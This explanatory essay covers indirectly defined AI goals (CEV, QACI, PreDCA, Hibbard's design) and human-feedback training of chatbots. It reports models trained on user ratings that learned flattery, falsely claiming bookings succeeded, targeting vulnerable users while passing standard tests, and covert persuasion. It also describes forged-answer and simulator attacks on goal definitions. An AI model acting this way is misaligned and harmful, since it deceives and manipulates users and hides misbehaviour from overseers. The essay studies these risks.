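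Yudkowsky makes a similar point about CEV. He wants to pose the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of "simple fact". For example, an AI might be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on something, even if it couldn't identify which people. He thinks such an estimate could be enough for emergencies.

This shows that an AI is allowed to estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimates will be good. Mathematicians have proved that the approximation for the primes works. Nobody has a comparable theorem about what a person would think after a thousand years, and nobody could run the definition to check. An AI might be right that she would oppose human extinction but wrong about nearly everything subtler. It might also put getting a better estimate ahead of almost everything else, and turn huge amounts of matter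 into computers to do so.

Christiano came to share some of these doubts. He said it wasn't clear that an AI able to gain power could reason about such an abstract definition, and he worried about relying on hypothetical people so unlike real ones. A later version grew out of research on getting AIs to report what they know. In it, people in ordinary-looking futures judge what should happen next, or delegate the judgement to slightly later versions of themselves. Such people should be easier for an AI to predict.

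That version moves the judges back into worlds the AI could bring about, so a person in one of those futures might realise that something went wrong earlier but keep quiet, because an honest report would favour a different future in which she doesn't exist. Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know how to handle this. The newer definition is still a sketch, and neither version has become a working design.

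### QACI: a day that really happened

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, relies on a real exchange between a person and a computer:

1. Before the AI starts, its computer generates a long random file, called the *question*, and sends it to the user.
2. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file, called the *answer*.
3. Only then does the rest of the AI's code start. Its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

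The random file marks a place in history where a different text could have been. In one version, the imagined text is a request for a utility function that represents human values. Each answer is included in the next imagined text, with a request for the same user, on the same day, to improve it. The chain ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase and contains a finished formula. A user could also request fifty chains with different starting hints, and another to compare the results.

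The goal is defined by what the user would have written on a particular day. That day is over before the AI does anything, so persuading her afterwards can't change what she would have written then.

Stating this mathematically is harder, because the laws of physics don't mention users or files. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, call a string of data stored somewhere in the world a *blob*. To locate one, they use a pair of programs, here called f and g. Program f splits a state of the world w into the blob b and everything else, τ. Program g puts a blob back:

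f(w) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = the world with b′ in place of b

Many pairs of programs could do this, and some of them are absurd. The definition gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and whose altered worlds share most of their past with the real one. The AI also gets two large files of observations, one made before the question and one after it, to help it work out which possible universe it is in and where in that universe it is. The files could include the AI's own code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia.

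The user's final answer is a rule r that gives every possible action a score. If the AI simply averages these rules, its score for action a is, in outline:

score(a) = Σ_L P(L) · Σ_r P(r | q′, L) · r(a)

L is a hypothesis about the universe and the location of the files in it, and q′ is the imagined question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The AI chooses a single action, a string of bits that a computer executes.

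Leake and Persson believe their formulas for QACI contain most of the critical details. But the formulas include the AI only as a program that makes good guesses about the score, and as of 2026 nobody has built such a program. Leake's index, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, lists the supporting posts, mostly from the research group Orthogonal.

### PreDCA: finding whoever built the AI

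Leake took part of the inspiration for QACI from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance*. In this design, the AI works out for itself who its user is:

1. *Detection.* For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which programs are running in it, and a human mind counts as a program. A program is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have acted in a way that would have stopped the AI's code from ever running.
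2. *Classification.* The user is a precursor, but so are her parents. The AI therefore looks for precursors that are intelligent agents and have an especially close causal connection to its existence.
3. *Assistance.* The AI infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy that maximises it.

The inference rests on the idea that if someone's behaviour is unusually good at achieving something, she probably wants it. A candidate utility function U gets the weight

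2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user's, judged by U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Suppose one candidate takes 5 bits to write, and one random policy in a thousand does as well by it as the user does. Its weight is about 31. Another takes 10 bits, but only one random policy in a million matches the user, which gives it a weight of about 977. If these are the only candidates, the longer one gets 97 percent of the probability.

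The reference point is the user as she was before the AI's code first ran. The AI can later change her values, but this has no effect on the goal because the person with the new values did not create the AI.

Unlike the other designs, PreDCA has no period of reflection. It relies on the formula to separate the user's goals from her mistakes. Leake proposed QACI partly because it is hard to predict whether such a formula would pick out the part of someone's mind that we would want an AI to serve. Another difficulty is that the formula will assign the user a single utility function even if she doesn't have one.

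Kosoy has said that inferring a utility function from behaviour needs much more research. A working version of PreDCA would need results that her wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, has yet to deliver. The programme seeks mathematical guarantees about agents that learn, and it was still active at the start of 2026. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* lists a February 2025 call for people interested in being mentored on it and a January 2026 call for mentorship through the research organisation PIBBSS.

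### Finding the wrong person

A goal defined by what one past person would say depends on how accurately the AI identifies her. In Christiano's proposal, a small error in the model of her mind could change what she concludes. Christiano responds to worries of this kind by arguing that the fragility of minds helps. A slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes bad predictions, so the AI can rule it out by checking them against the record.

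That reply works well for errors that show up in the record. It applies less well to a model that matches the person through a month of recordings and then departs from her in year 300 of her reflection, when there is nothing to compare it with.

A hostile party could also try to take the user's place. Someone, perhaps another AI, could create many copies of QACI's question file and attach its own answers. Suppose the AI gives 90 percent of the weight to the real user and 10 percent to the attacker, and both score actions from 0 to 1:

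| Action | User's score | Attacker's score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.540 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 0.595 |

The AI chooses B, although the user preferred A. The attacker's share would have to fall below about 5 percent for A to win.

Leake and Persson propose two defences against forged answers. If several states of the world contain a matching file, the definition uses those closest in time to the point where its search starts, which makes later forgeries less useful. A genuine answer must also carry a *signature*, a code that the designers can compute but the AI can't. Leake and Persson suggest a signature that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. The signature function has to resist even tricks that only a superintelligent AI would find, and they assume that such a function exists without supplying one.

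The worrying hypotheses in PreDCA are those in which the AI's world is a simulation. The simulators could have prevented the AI from existing, so they are precursors too. They could make themselves appear more closely connected to the AI than the user does, and the AI would then serve them. Kosoy responds by setting a threshold for who counts as a user and filtering the candidates further. But simulators who know the threshold could arrange to meet it and exclude the real user.

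An attacker might also threaten the AI without changing its goal. *an argument against indirect normativity* led to a dispute over whether distant agents could blackmail an AI with an indirectly defined goal. One reply was that blackmail is a danger for any AI that makes decisions in certain ways, however its designers define its goal. That seems right, so blackmail isn't a reason to prefer a directly written goal. Leake and Persson consider combining scoring rules through a form of bargaining instead of averaging, so that threats between the rules have less effect.

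### When reflection goes wrong

The right person may still reach a bad conclusion. Christiano's simulated person could spend longer than all of recorded history alone with a computer. Even if no AI manipulates her, she might go mad, become obsessed with one argument, or slowly turn into someone whose values her original self would hate.

Yudkowsky had ruled out one form of this eight years earlier, saying that CEV should not extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell", because growing up among other people is part of what makes people nicer. He also saw that the result could depend on chance. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and different possible versions of him would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky treats such disagreement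 as spread, which should make the AI more cautious.

QACI has a different safeguard. Every imagined user starts fresh on the same morning and never lives through more than a day, so she can't go mad over centuries. But the file she passes on can pick up errors. If each handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error that no later user noticed, only about 14 percent of chains would get through 2,000 handovers without one. Running many chains and comparing them would catch accidental errors, but not a mistake that this user tends to make every time, such as finding a certain bad argument convincing.

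In his later research agenda, Armstrong avoids long reflection and aims to build a utility function from a person's preferences at or around a particular time t. The method collects *partial preferences*, which are comparisons the person makes in her own mental picture of a situation, such as wishing she were rich instead of poor. It fills the gaps with the answers she would give to short hypothetical questions, chosen so that they barely change her. It then weights and combines the preferences, taking into account which of them she endorses.

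An AI can't improve its score by changing the person later, because t is fixed and the questions are hypothetical. Armstrong warns that if people reflect for very long, their values may drift, or change at random until they happen to settle. His approach corrects factual mistakes but not bad values. If the person is a bigot at time t, the utility function will reflect that bigotry, unless she also wishes she weren't a bigot.

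In these designs, a goal based on little reflection keeps the person's present faults, while one based on a lot of reflection depends heavily on the conditions in which she reflects, such as how long she has, whom she can talk to and what she reads first. Somebody has to choose those conditions. She could choose better ones herself after some reflection, but somebody would still have to choose the conditions for that first reflection.

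### People who disagree now

The protection against manipulation also blocks honest objections. If the user later learns something and tells the AI that its goal is mistaken, her words are at most evidence about what her past self would have concluded. An AI that is confident in its estimate of that conclusion will keep pursuing the same goal. Leake considers locking in the user's values desirable, and the past user could in principle have thought of the same objection. But one person, or even a small group, is a narrow basis for a goal that affects everybody, and people born later have no say in it.

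Yudkowsky is uneasy about this kind of authority between people. He says that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer is final, because humans are bad at extrapolating each other and too keen to interfere for someone's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. In his view, CEV would have no moral authority and nobody would be obliged to agree with it, but it would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. A person who objected might therefore get no veto and no explanation, at least until people became wise enough for what he calls direct voting.

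His main safeguard is a *Last Judge*, someone the programmers could appoint before the launch to look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. He isn't sure this is a good idea, because even a good future would contain things that shock people today. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been so disturbed by interracial marriage that he doubted whether to abolish slavery.

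Yudkowsky also accepts that most people might turn out to be selfish even after reflection. If 80 percent were, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the process. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to add a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone. The programmers may switch the AI off before the final launch, but they may not steer it.

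The past person's conclusions might protect living people better than any of these safeguards. She could decide that manipulation is wrong in itself and give a low score to every future that contains it. This would also counter indirect incentives, such as the assistant's reason to frighten its user into attending language lessons. But it would work only if she reached that conclusion and the AI predicted it correctly. If she cared only about whether people learned the language, the AI would still have a reason to frighten them.

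She might also decide that living people should govern themselves, and write a utility function that gives weight to whatever they want at the time. The AI could then raise its score by changing what they want, which is the problem she was supposed to solve. To prevent this, she would need a way to tell which changes in people's values are legitimate. She would have far more time to find one than today's designers, but they would have to start the AI without knowing whether she would succeed.

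## Fixed and live human judgements in the training of language models

Companies train chatbots on people's judgements, not on Hibbard's formula or CEV. Every judgement comes from a person at a particular moment, so each training method has a reference point, even if nobody chose it.

### From ratings to a trained model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Its main steps are:

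1. A company trains a language model to predict text, using a huge collection of writing.
2. It trains the model further on examples of good answers.
3. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer.
4. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means 73 percent.
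5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

People judge answers only in the third step. After that, the reward model replaces them and can score millions of answers that no person reads. Companies also add other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them.

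### Whose judgement the score reflects

Carroll and colleagues match training methods to the objectives they analyse, and the match depends partly on what counts as a step. If each *token* (a word or piece of a word) is a step, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater scores an answer in the state of mind she has after reading it. A flattering or confident answer can change that state of mind before she scores it. If a whole reply is a step, the same training resembles *myopic reward*, which counts only the score of the next step.

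| Training method | One step is | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Raters compare finished answers, and the model trains on single answers | A token | Final reward |
| The same | A reply | Myopic reward |
| The user rates the whole conversation when it ends | A reply | Final reward |
| The user rates each reply as it arrives, and the model maximises the total | A reply | Live evaluation |
| A reward model learns what people want beforehand, and the model then maximises its score over long simulated conversations | A reply | Initial reward |

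The match with initial reward holds only if giving ratings doesn't change people's preferences much. As far as Carroll and colleagues knew in 2024, live evaluation over whole conversations was not common practice for chatbots.

All these matches are approximate. They require, among other things, that a conversation contains enough information to work out the person's state of mind. Otherwise the reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods, and the resulting standard may be one that nobody holds. Carroll and colleagues therefore think their matches probably make current practice look better than it is.

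The rater is often a paid worker rather than the user, and the model's direct incentive is then to influence the worker. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the worker who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If users give the ratings, the model can learn to use different tricks on different people.

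### Training on users' own ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

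| Task | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
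| Politics | An answer to a political question | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Little of this is preference manipulation in the strict sense. In the therapy and politics tasks, the model flatters wishes and opinions that the user already has. In the booking task, it gives the user a false belief. The advice task comes closest. The model's first reply affects whether the user tries the harmful thing, and trying it puts her in a better mood when she rates the second reply. Williams and colleagues built this mood effect into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. The task therefore shows that a model can learn through training to influence users in ways that raise its ratings, but not how often such influence would raise ratings from real people.

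In another version of the therapy task, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests rarely contained the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

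The researchers tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. But the model did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter often missed this.

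These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow persuasion like that in the ten-day example, where the assistant gives up reward at first to gain more later.

The model in the therapy task could tell which users wanted encouragement. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

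The original model told about 34 percent of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of validation-seekers among the training users. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave people no measurable protection. Across the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seekers, the share rose by 11 points for people who asked and 13 points for those who didn't. When the simulated users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly targeted the validation-seekers, as in the therapy task.

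When people's wishes are hidden, the mix of people who supply the ratings helps set the standard for everyone, including users who want the opposite. Zhang and colleagues started from an existing set of simulated users, about 25 percent of whom were validation-seekers.

### The GPT-4o update

A well-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

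In its early assessment, OpenAI attributes the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked good separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably made the flattery worse, but it does not give the effect of the ratings alone.

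The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on a model trained partly on users' ratings. The trial and the training both relied on what people thought of the replies soon after reading them, so flattery that raised ratings in training would also raise them in the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they applied a different standard.

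*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that flaws in human feedback can lead models to put agreement before accuracy. It measured how much reward models favour agreement, across several models and datasets, and found that this predicted the direction in which the trained models' behaviour shifted.

### Asking people later

OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to change how it used feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help when people come to regret what an AI did, but not when the AI has changed them so that they never regret it.

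*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, includes both kinds of case. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the researchers looked for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left a moral judgement or a personal decision to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

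Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement still rated their conversations better than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote for them, gave much lower ratings. This difference is partly due to how the researchers identified the second group, which was often by its expressions of regret. But it shows why later ratings can miss a change in belief, because the rater still holds the false belief.

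*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with false beliefs by showing raters what happens next. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer's true utility is −1 if she buys a product that lacks a feature she needs, and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product meets her need, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television costs 400 and she buys another suitable one for 500, her utility is 0.8.

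A chatbot was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but true utility fell below zero because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In an alternative method, another model simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the customer rates the chatbot after seeing whether the product met their need. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility. The later ratings also gave better results in a study with human participants.

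The simulation of the outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't make a bad product look good in hindsight by praising it. But this assumes the customer's preferences stay fixed. If the chatbot had persuaded her that she didn't care about the feature, she might be happy with a product that lacks it. Hindsight would correct her beliefs about the product, but she would still judge it by her changed values.

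The remedies Sharma and colleagues suggest include training on longer-term outcomes, having assistants check in with users from time to time, and personalised models that record a user's values. Such a model could evaluate a conversation by what the user valued before it began, which would bring training closer to an initial reference point.

### How far AI can move people

The choice of reference point matters more if AI can change people a lot. Recent experiments have measured changes in people's choices, opinions and donations, but it is harder to say how much of this was a change in their values.

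In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser, and rated them again. Some advisers tried to help, while others had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option.

In the emotional dilemmas, about 42 percent of choices moved to a harmful option after a talk with a manipulative adviser, compared with 13 percent with a neutral one. In the financial dilemmas, about 60 percent did so with the manipulative advisers; for the neutral one, the paper gives both 28 and 36 percent. Giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics made little difference to people's choices.

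The advisers also changed participants' ratings, and so what people said they preferred. But someone may rate an option higher only because of a false belief about it. Ratings were measured once, right after the conversation, in situations with no real consequences. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can change people's choices, but only weak evidence that it can change their tastes.

It also shows that live ratings may give little protection against manipulation. In the emotional dilemmas, 86 percent of people found the simpler manipulative adviser helpful, compared with 87 percent for the neutral one.

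*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In text conversations about political issues in Britain, AI moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

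The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that much of the effect worked through people's beliefs.

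Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new decision about donating. But immediate ratings are collected when the effect is strongest, so training on them can reward influence even if it doesn't last.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For the first four weeks, it did not try to persuade anyone. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive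 conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific proposal, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. But people who had more such conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a long argument. Users were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

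This result suggests that a slow, covert campaign to change people's values is less likely to be worthwhile for present chatbots. However, the chatbot was following a cautious instruction and had not been trained with rewards for changing minds. Such training might find more effective methods. Velez and colleagues also used an open reward model to score replies to the same user messages, and covert replies scored higher than openly persuasive ones. Training against a similar reward model could therefore favour covert persuasion.

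Neither this experiment nor the one by Hackenburg and colleagues distinguishes changes in values from changes in beliefs. Someone may turn against basic income because she cares less about poverty, or because she now thinks the payments would raise prices.

### What a fixed reward model changes

Suppose a company trains a reward model once, on judgements people made before using the assistant, and never changes it. In the ten-day example, the cheap product then scores 2 a day however much the user comes to like it, so persuading her no longer raises the score.

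This protection fails if the reward model's score depends on the user's present mood. The input to a reward model is usually the whole conversation, including the user's messages. If it was trained on ratings that people gave in the moment, it has learned that people who sound delighted give high ratings. Even if its internal settings never change, it still gives the cheap product a 9 when the conversation shows that the user has come to love it, so the reference point still moves with the user's preferences.

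Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the reward based on simulated users' emotions with another model's ratings of each dialogue. This judge did not see the user's hidden goal, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Among people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, the trained model still excused 13 percentage points more when half the simulated users in training were validation-seekers than when none were. The increase under the original reward was 17 points. The judge could read the users' reactions, so their wish for validation probably still affected its ratings. A designer could hide those reactions, but the judge would then also miss a user saying that the advice hadn't worked.

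A fixed reward model keeps its errors, as does the fixed model of people's values in Hibbard's design. If the reward model scores confident answers slightly too high, the language model learns to sound confident.

Some of these errors come from raters misled by the language model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which RLHF taught models to win human raters' approval for wrong answers to factual and coding questions. If a rater approves a program because its fault is well hidden, the reward model learns to score such programs highly, and freezing the reward model afterwards preserves the mistake. The risk grows when a company repeats the process, because the raters then compare answers from a model already trained to win approval from people like them.

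Companies do repeat this training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training after the initial text-prediction stage. New ratings can correct old errors and keep up with people's changing preferences, but ratings from people who use the assistant may also reflect its influence on them. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not undo lock-in. If the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content when the company collects new ratings.

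Retraining can also spread a preference that few people had at first. Suppose 20 percent of users want validation, and each version of an assistant leads a tenth of the remaining users to want it too. After four rounds of retraining, about 48 percent of users want validation. If the relationship that Zhang and colleagues measured held here, the assistant would excuse people who were at fault about 9 to 12 percentage points more often than at the start. As in the earlier example of the news summaries, this can happen even if no version gains anything by changing its users.

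A company could limit this by keeping some of its original ratings, but those go out of date as people change for other reasons. It could also collect new ratings from people who have never used the assistant. These people become harder to find as more people use the assistant, and they may differ from its users in other ways.

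## What these definitions cost to compute

When a company trains a chatbot against a reward model, scoring an answer takes one pass through a network. Hibbard's definition requires modeling the world and the people in it, searching through possible futures, and asking each modeled person about each future. Definitions that use the preferences people would have had without the AI also require predicting that counterfactual world, which nobody can observe.

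### Learning the environment model

Hibbard's observing agent looks for the program that best explains the record, and it favours short programs. There are infinitely many programs, so it isn't obvious that the search ever ends. Hibbard proves that it does:

1. One program can always reproduce the record, because it is just a table that lists the observations in order. Call its length n bits.
2. The table predicts the record with probability 1, so its score equals its prior probability, 2^−n.
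3. No program can do better than probability 1, so any program longer than n bits scores less than 2^−n.
4. The best program therefore has at most n bits, and the agent can check every program up to that length.

Each check also finishes, because Hibbard allows only programs with limited memory and loops that repeat a fixed number of times. AIXI includes programs that may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which of them will stop.

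The best program is usually shorter than the table. Suppose the table takes 100 bits. A 60-bit program that gives the record a probability of 2^−30 scores 2^−90, about a thousand times the table's score. But to be sure of finding the best program, the agent may have to check about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of bits. At a billion strings per second, that would take about 80 trillion years, and each extra bit in the table doubles the time. The table grows with the record, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history.

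Hibbard accepts that this procedure is "not practical" but values the proof because it gives the theory a definition that a computer could in principle evaluate. He ends his 2012 paper by saying that computationally feasible versions would be useful. He also shows that, under certain conditions, the most probable program becomes the true one as the record grows. He thinks this would take far too long to matter in a universe as complicated as ours.

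One of his shortcuts is to give the programming language built-in functions for known physical, economic and social processes. A program's length includes the call to such a function but not its definition. If a function takes 500 bits to write and 10 to call, every program that uses it becomes 490 bits shorter, and the search strongly favours those programs. The designers' assumptions therefore shape the model. If they build in a mistaken theory of how people respond to persuasion, the agent needs a lot of contrary evidence to abandon it.

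### Planning

Once the agent has a model, it has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, every next action, and so on. With 10 actions and 10 observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by 100, so five steps give 10^10 histories. If the agent asks 1,000 model humans about each history and samples 100 answers from each person, it conducts 10^15 interviews. At a million interviews a second, they take about 32 years. A sixth step raises the time to more than 3,000 years.

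The agent can save work by sampling observations. If it considers three observations after each action instead of ten, five steps give 30^5 end points, or about 24 million. That is about 400 times fewer, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Planners can also save work by merging histories that lead to the same situation, if the utility function allows it. Carroll and colleagues show that an ordinary planner can handle any rule for scoring whole histories if its description of the present includes the full history so far. Live evaluation needs only the person's current cognitive state. Suppose the world and the person's mind have 100 possible combined states, and the AI has 10 actions. At the fifth decision, a planner using live evaluation has 100 cases to consider, while one that needs the whole history may have 10^12.

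A fixed reference point can take less computation than this. For initial reward, the planner only needs to store the person's starting cognitive state, which never changes. Rules take much more computation when they depend on how a future came about. For example, the user whose assistant frightened her into attending language lessons might object if she knew about the fright. A designer could save memory by storing only whether the assistant had ever frightened her, but would then have to know in advance which facts she would care about.

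### Interviewing the model humans

The agent doesn't have to interview everyone. It can pick a person at random, simulate one interview, write down the rating and repeat. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of independent samples, gives a number of interviews that is always enough:

number of interviews = ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the error the designer will tolerate and δ is the chance of a larger error. On a 0-to-1 scale, an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,500 interviews, regardless of the size of the population. Asking eight billion people 100 times each would take 800 billion interviews, about 43 million times as many. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many interviews.

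Hibbard's formula applies a concave function f to each person's average rating. If the agent applies f to single answers instead, it gives too low a score to people whose answers vary. With the earlier example, f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, the agent can avoid this by asking each sampled person twice, independently, and replacing x² with the product of the two answers.

The harder step is finding a state of the model human that fits the record. The agent can't do this by rerunning the program until its output matches. If the program gives each of 1,000 recorded observations a probability of 0.8, a run reproduces them all about once in 10^97 attempts. Practical methods keep a collection of likely states and update it as the record grows, which adds another source of error.

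Hibbard proposes estimating the sums over the model's internal histories by sampling. He also suggests dividing the model into modules, so that an interview uses only the part that represents one person's conversation. This avoids simulating everyone else, but it leaves out anything that person would have learned by discussing the future with friends.

Sampling can estimate an average, but it can't reliably detect a veto. ParetoUD gives a veto to every self the AI could produce, so it fails if sampling misses a single objector. If one self in a million objects, sampling 18,500 selves at random has less than a 2 percent chance of finding it.

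### Choosing the highest of many estimates

The 18,500 figure covers one future. To rate a million futures and be 95 percent confident that every rating is within 0.01, the agent needs about 87,500 interviews per future. For the 10^10 end points in the planning example, it needs about 134,000 per end point, or 1.3 × 10^15 in all. That is slightly more than the original count, so sampling people doesn't solve the problem of having too many futures. The agent can drop poor futures early, since about 185 interviews place a rating within 0.1.

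The agent still tends to pick overrated futures, but the error is small. If it conducts 18,500 interviews about each of a million equally good futures, the one it picks may look nearly 0.02 better than it is. The agent can correct this estimate by interviewing a fresh sample about that future.

Fresh interviews don't help when the model itself is wrong, because the same mistake returns each time. The agent is then drawn toward the futures that the model understands least. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary futures worth 0.70, which the model rates with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. There are also 1,000 strange futures worth 0.60, and the errors there have a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so the best-looking futures compare as follows:

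| Kind of future | True value | Highest estimate | After subtracting two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Strange | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

An agent that chooses the future with the highest estimate picks a strange one and gets 0.60. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty corrects the choice here, but only because the agent knows how unreliable its model is in strange futures. An agent that learned its model from ordinary life would have little evidence of this.

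### Replacing the interview with a score

A frozen reward model needs no interviews. Suppose a language model serves as the model human, and each interview takes 10,000 words or pieces of words, with one pass through the network for each. Then 18,500 interviews take 185 million passes, while a reward model of the same size takes one.

A reward model evaluates a future in less detail than a model human, who can look around it, ask for more information and notice something the designer never thought of. The reward model only returns a number for whatever text it receives. It also usually gives a single rating for the whole population, so the agent can't tell whether a rating of 0.5 means that everyone is moderately content or that half the people are miserable. Without separate ratings for each person, the agent can't apply Hibbard's extra weight for the worst off.

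A designer could combine the methods by running full interviews about a few thousand futures and training a network to predict the results. The network will be most accurate for futures like those in its training set, which brings back the problem of strange futures. Hibbard's self-modelling agent similarly learns to predict the value of its actions, and he suggests deep learning as one way to do this.

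### Estimating a world without the AI

Forecasting natural preferences takes data as well as computing power. Carroll and colleagues outline how a designer could collect the data by grouping people who share a cognitive state, learning one reward function for each group, and estimating from records of many people how they move between states. This approach assumes that different people can share a cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that the records cover every state that matters.

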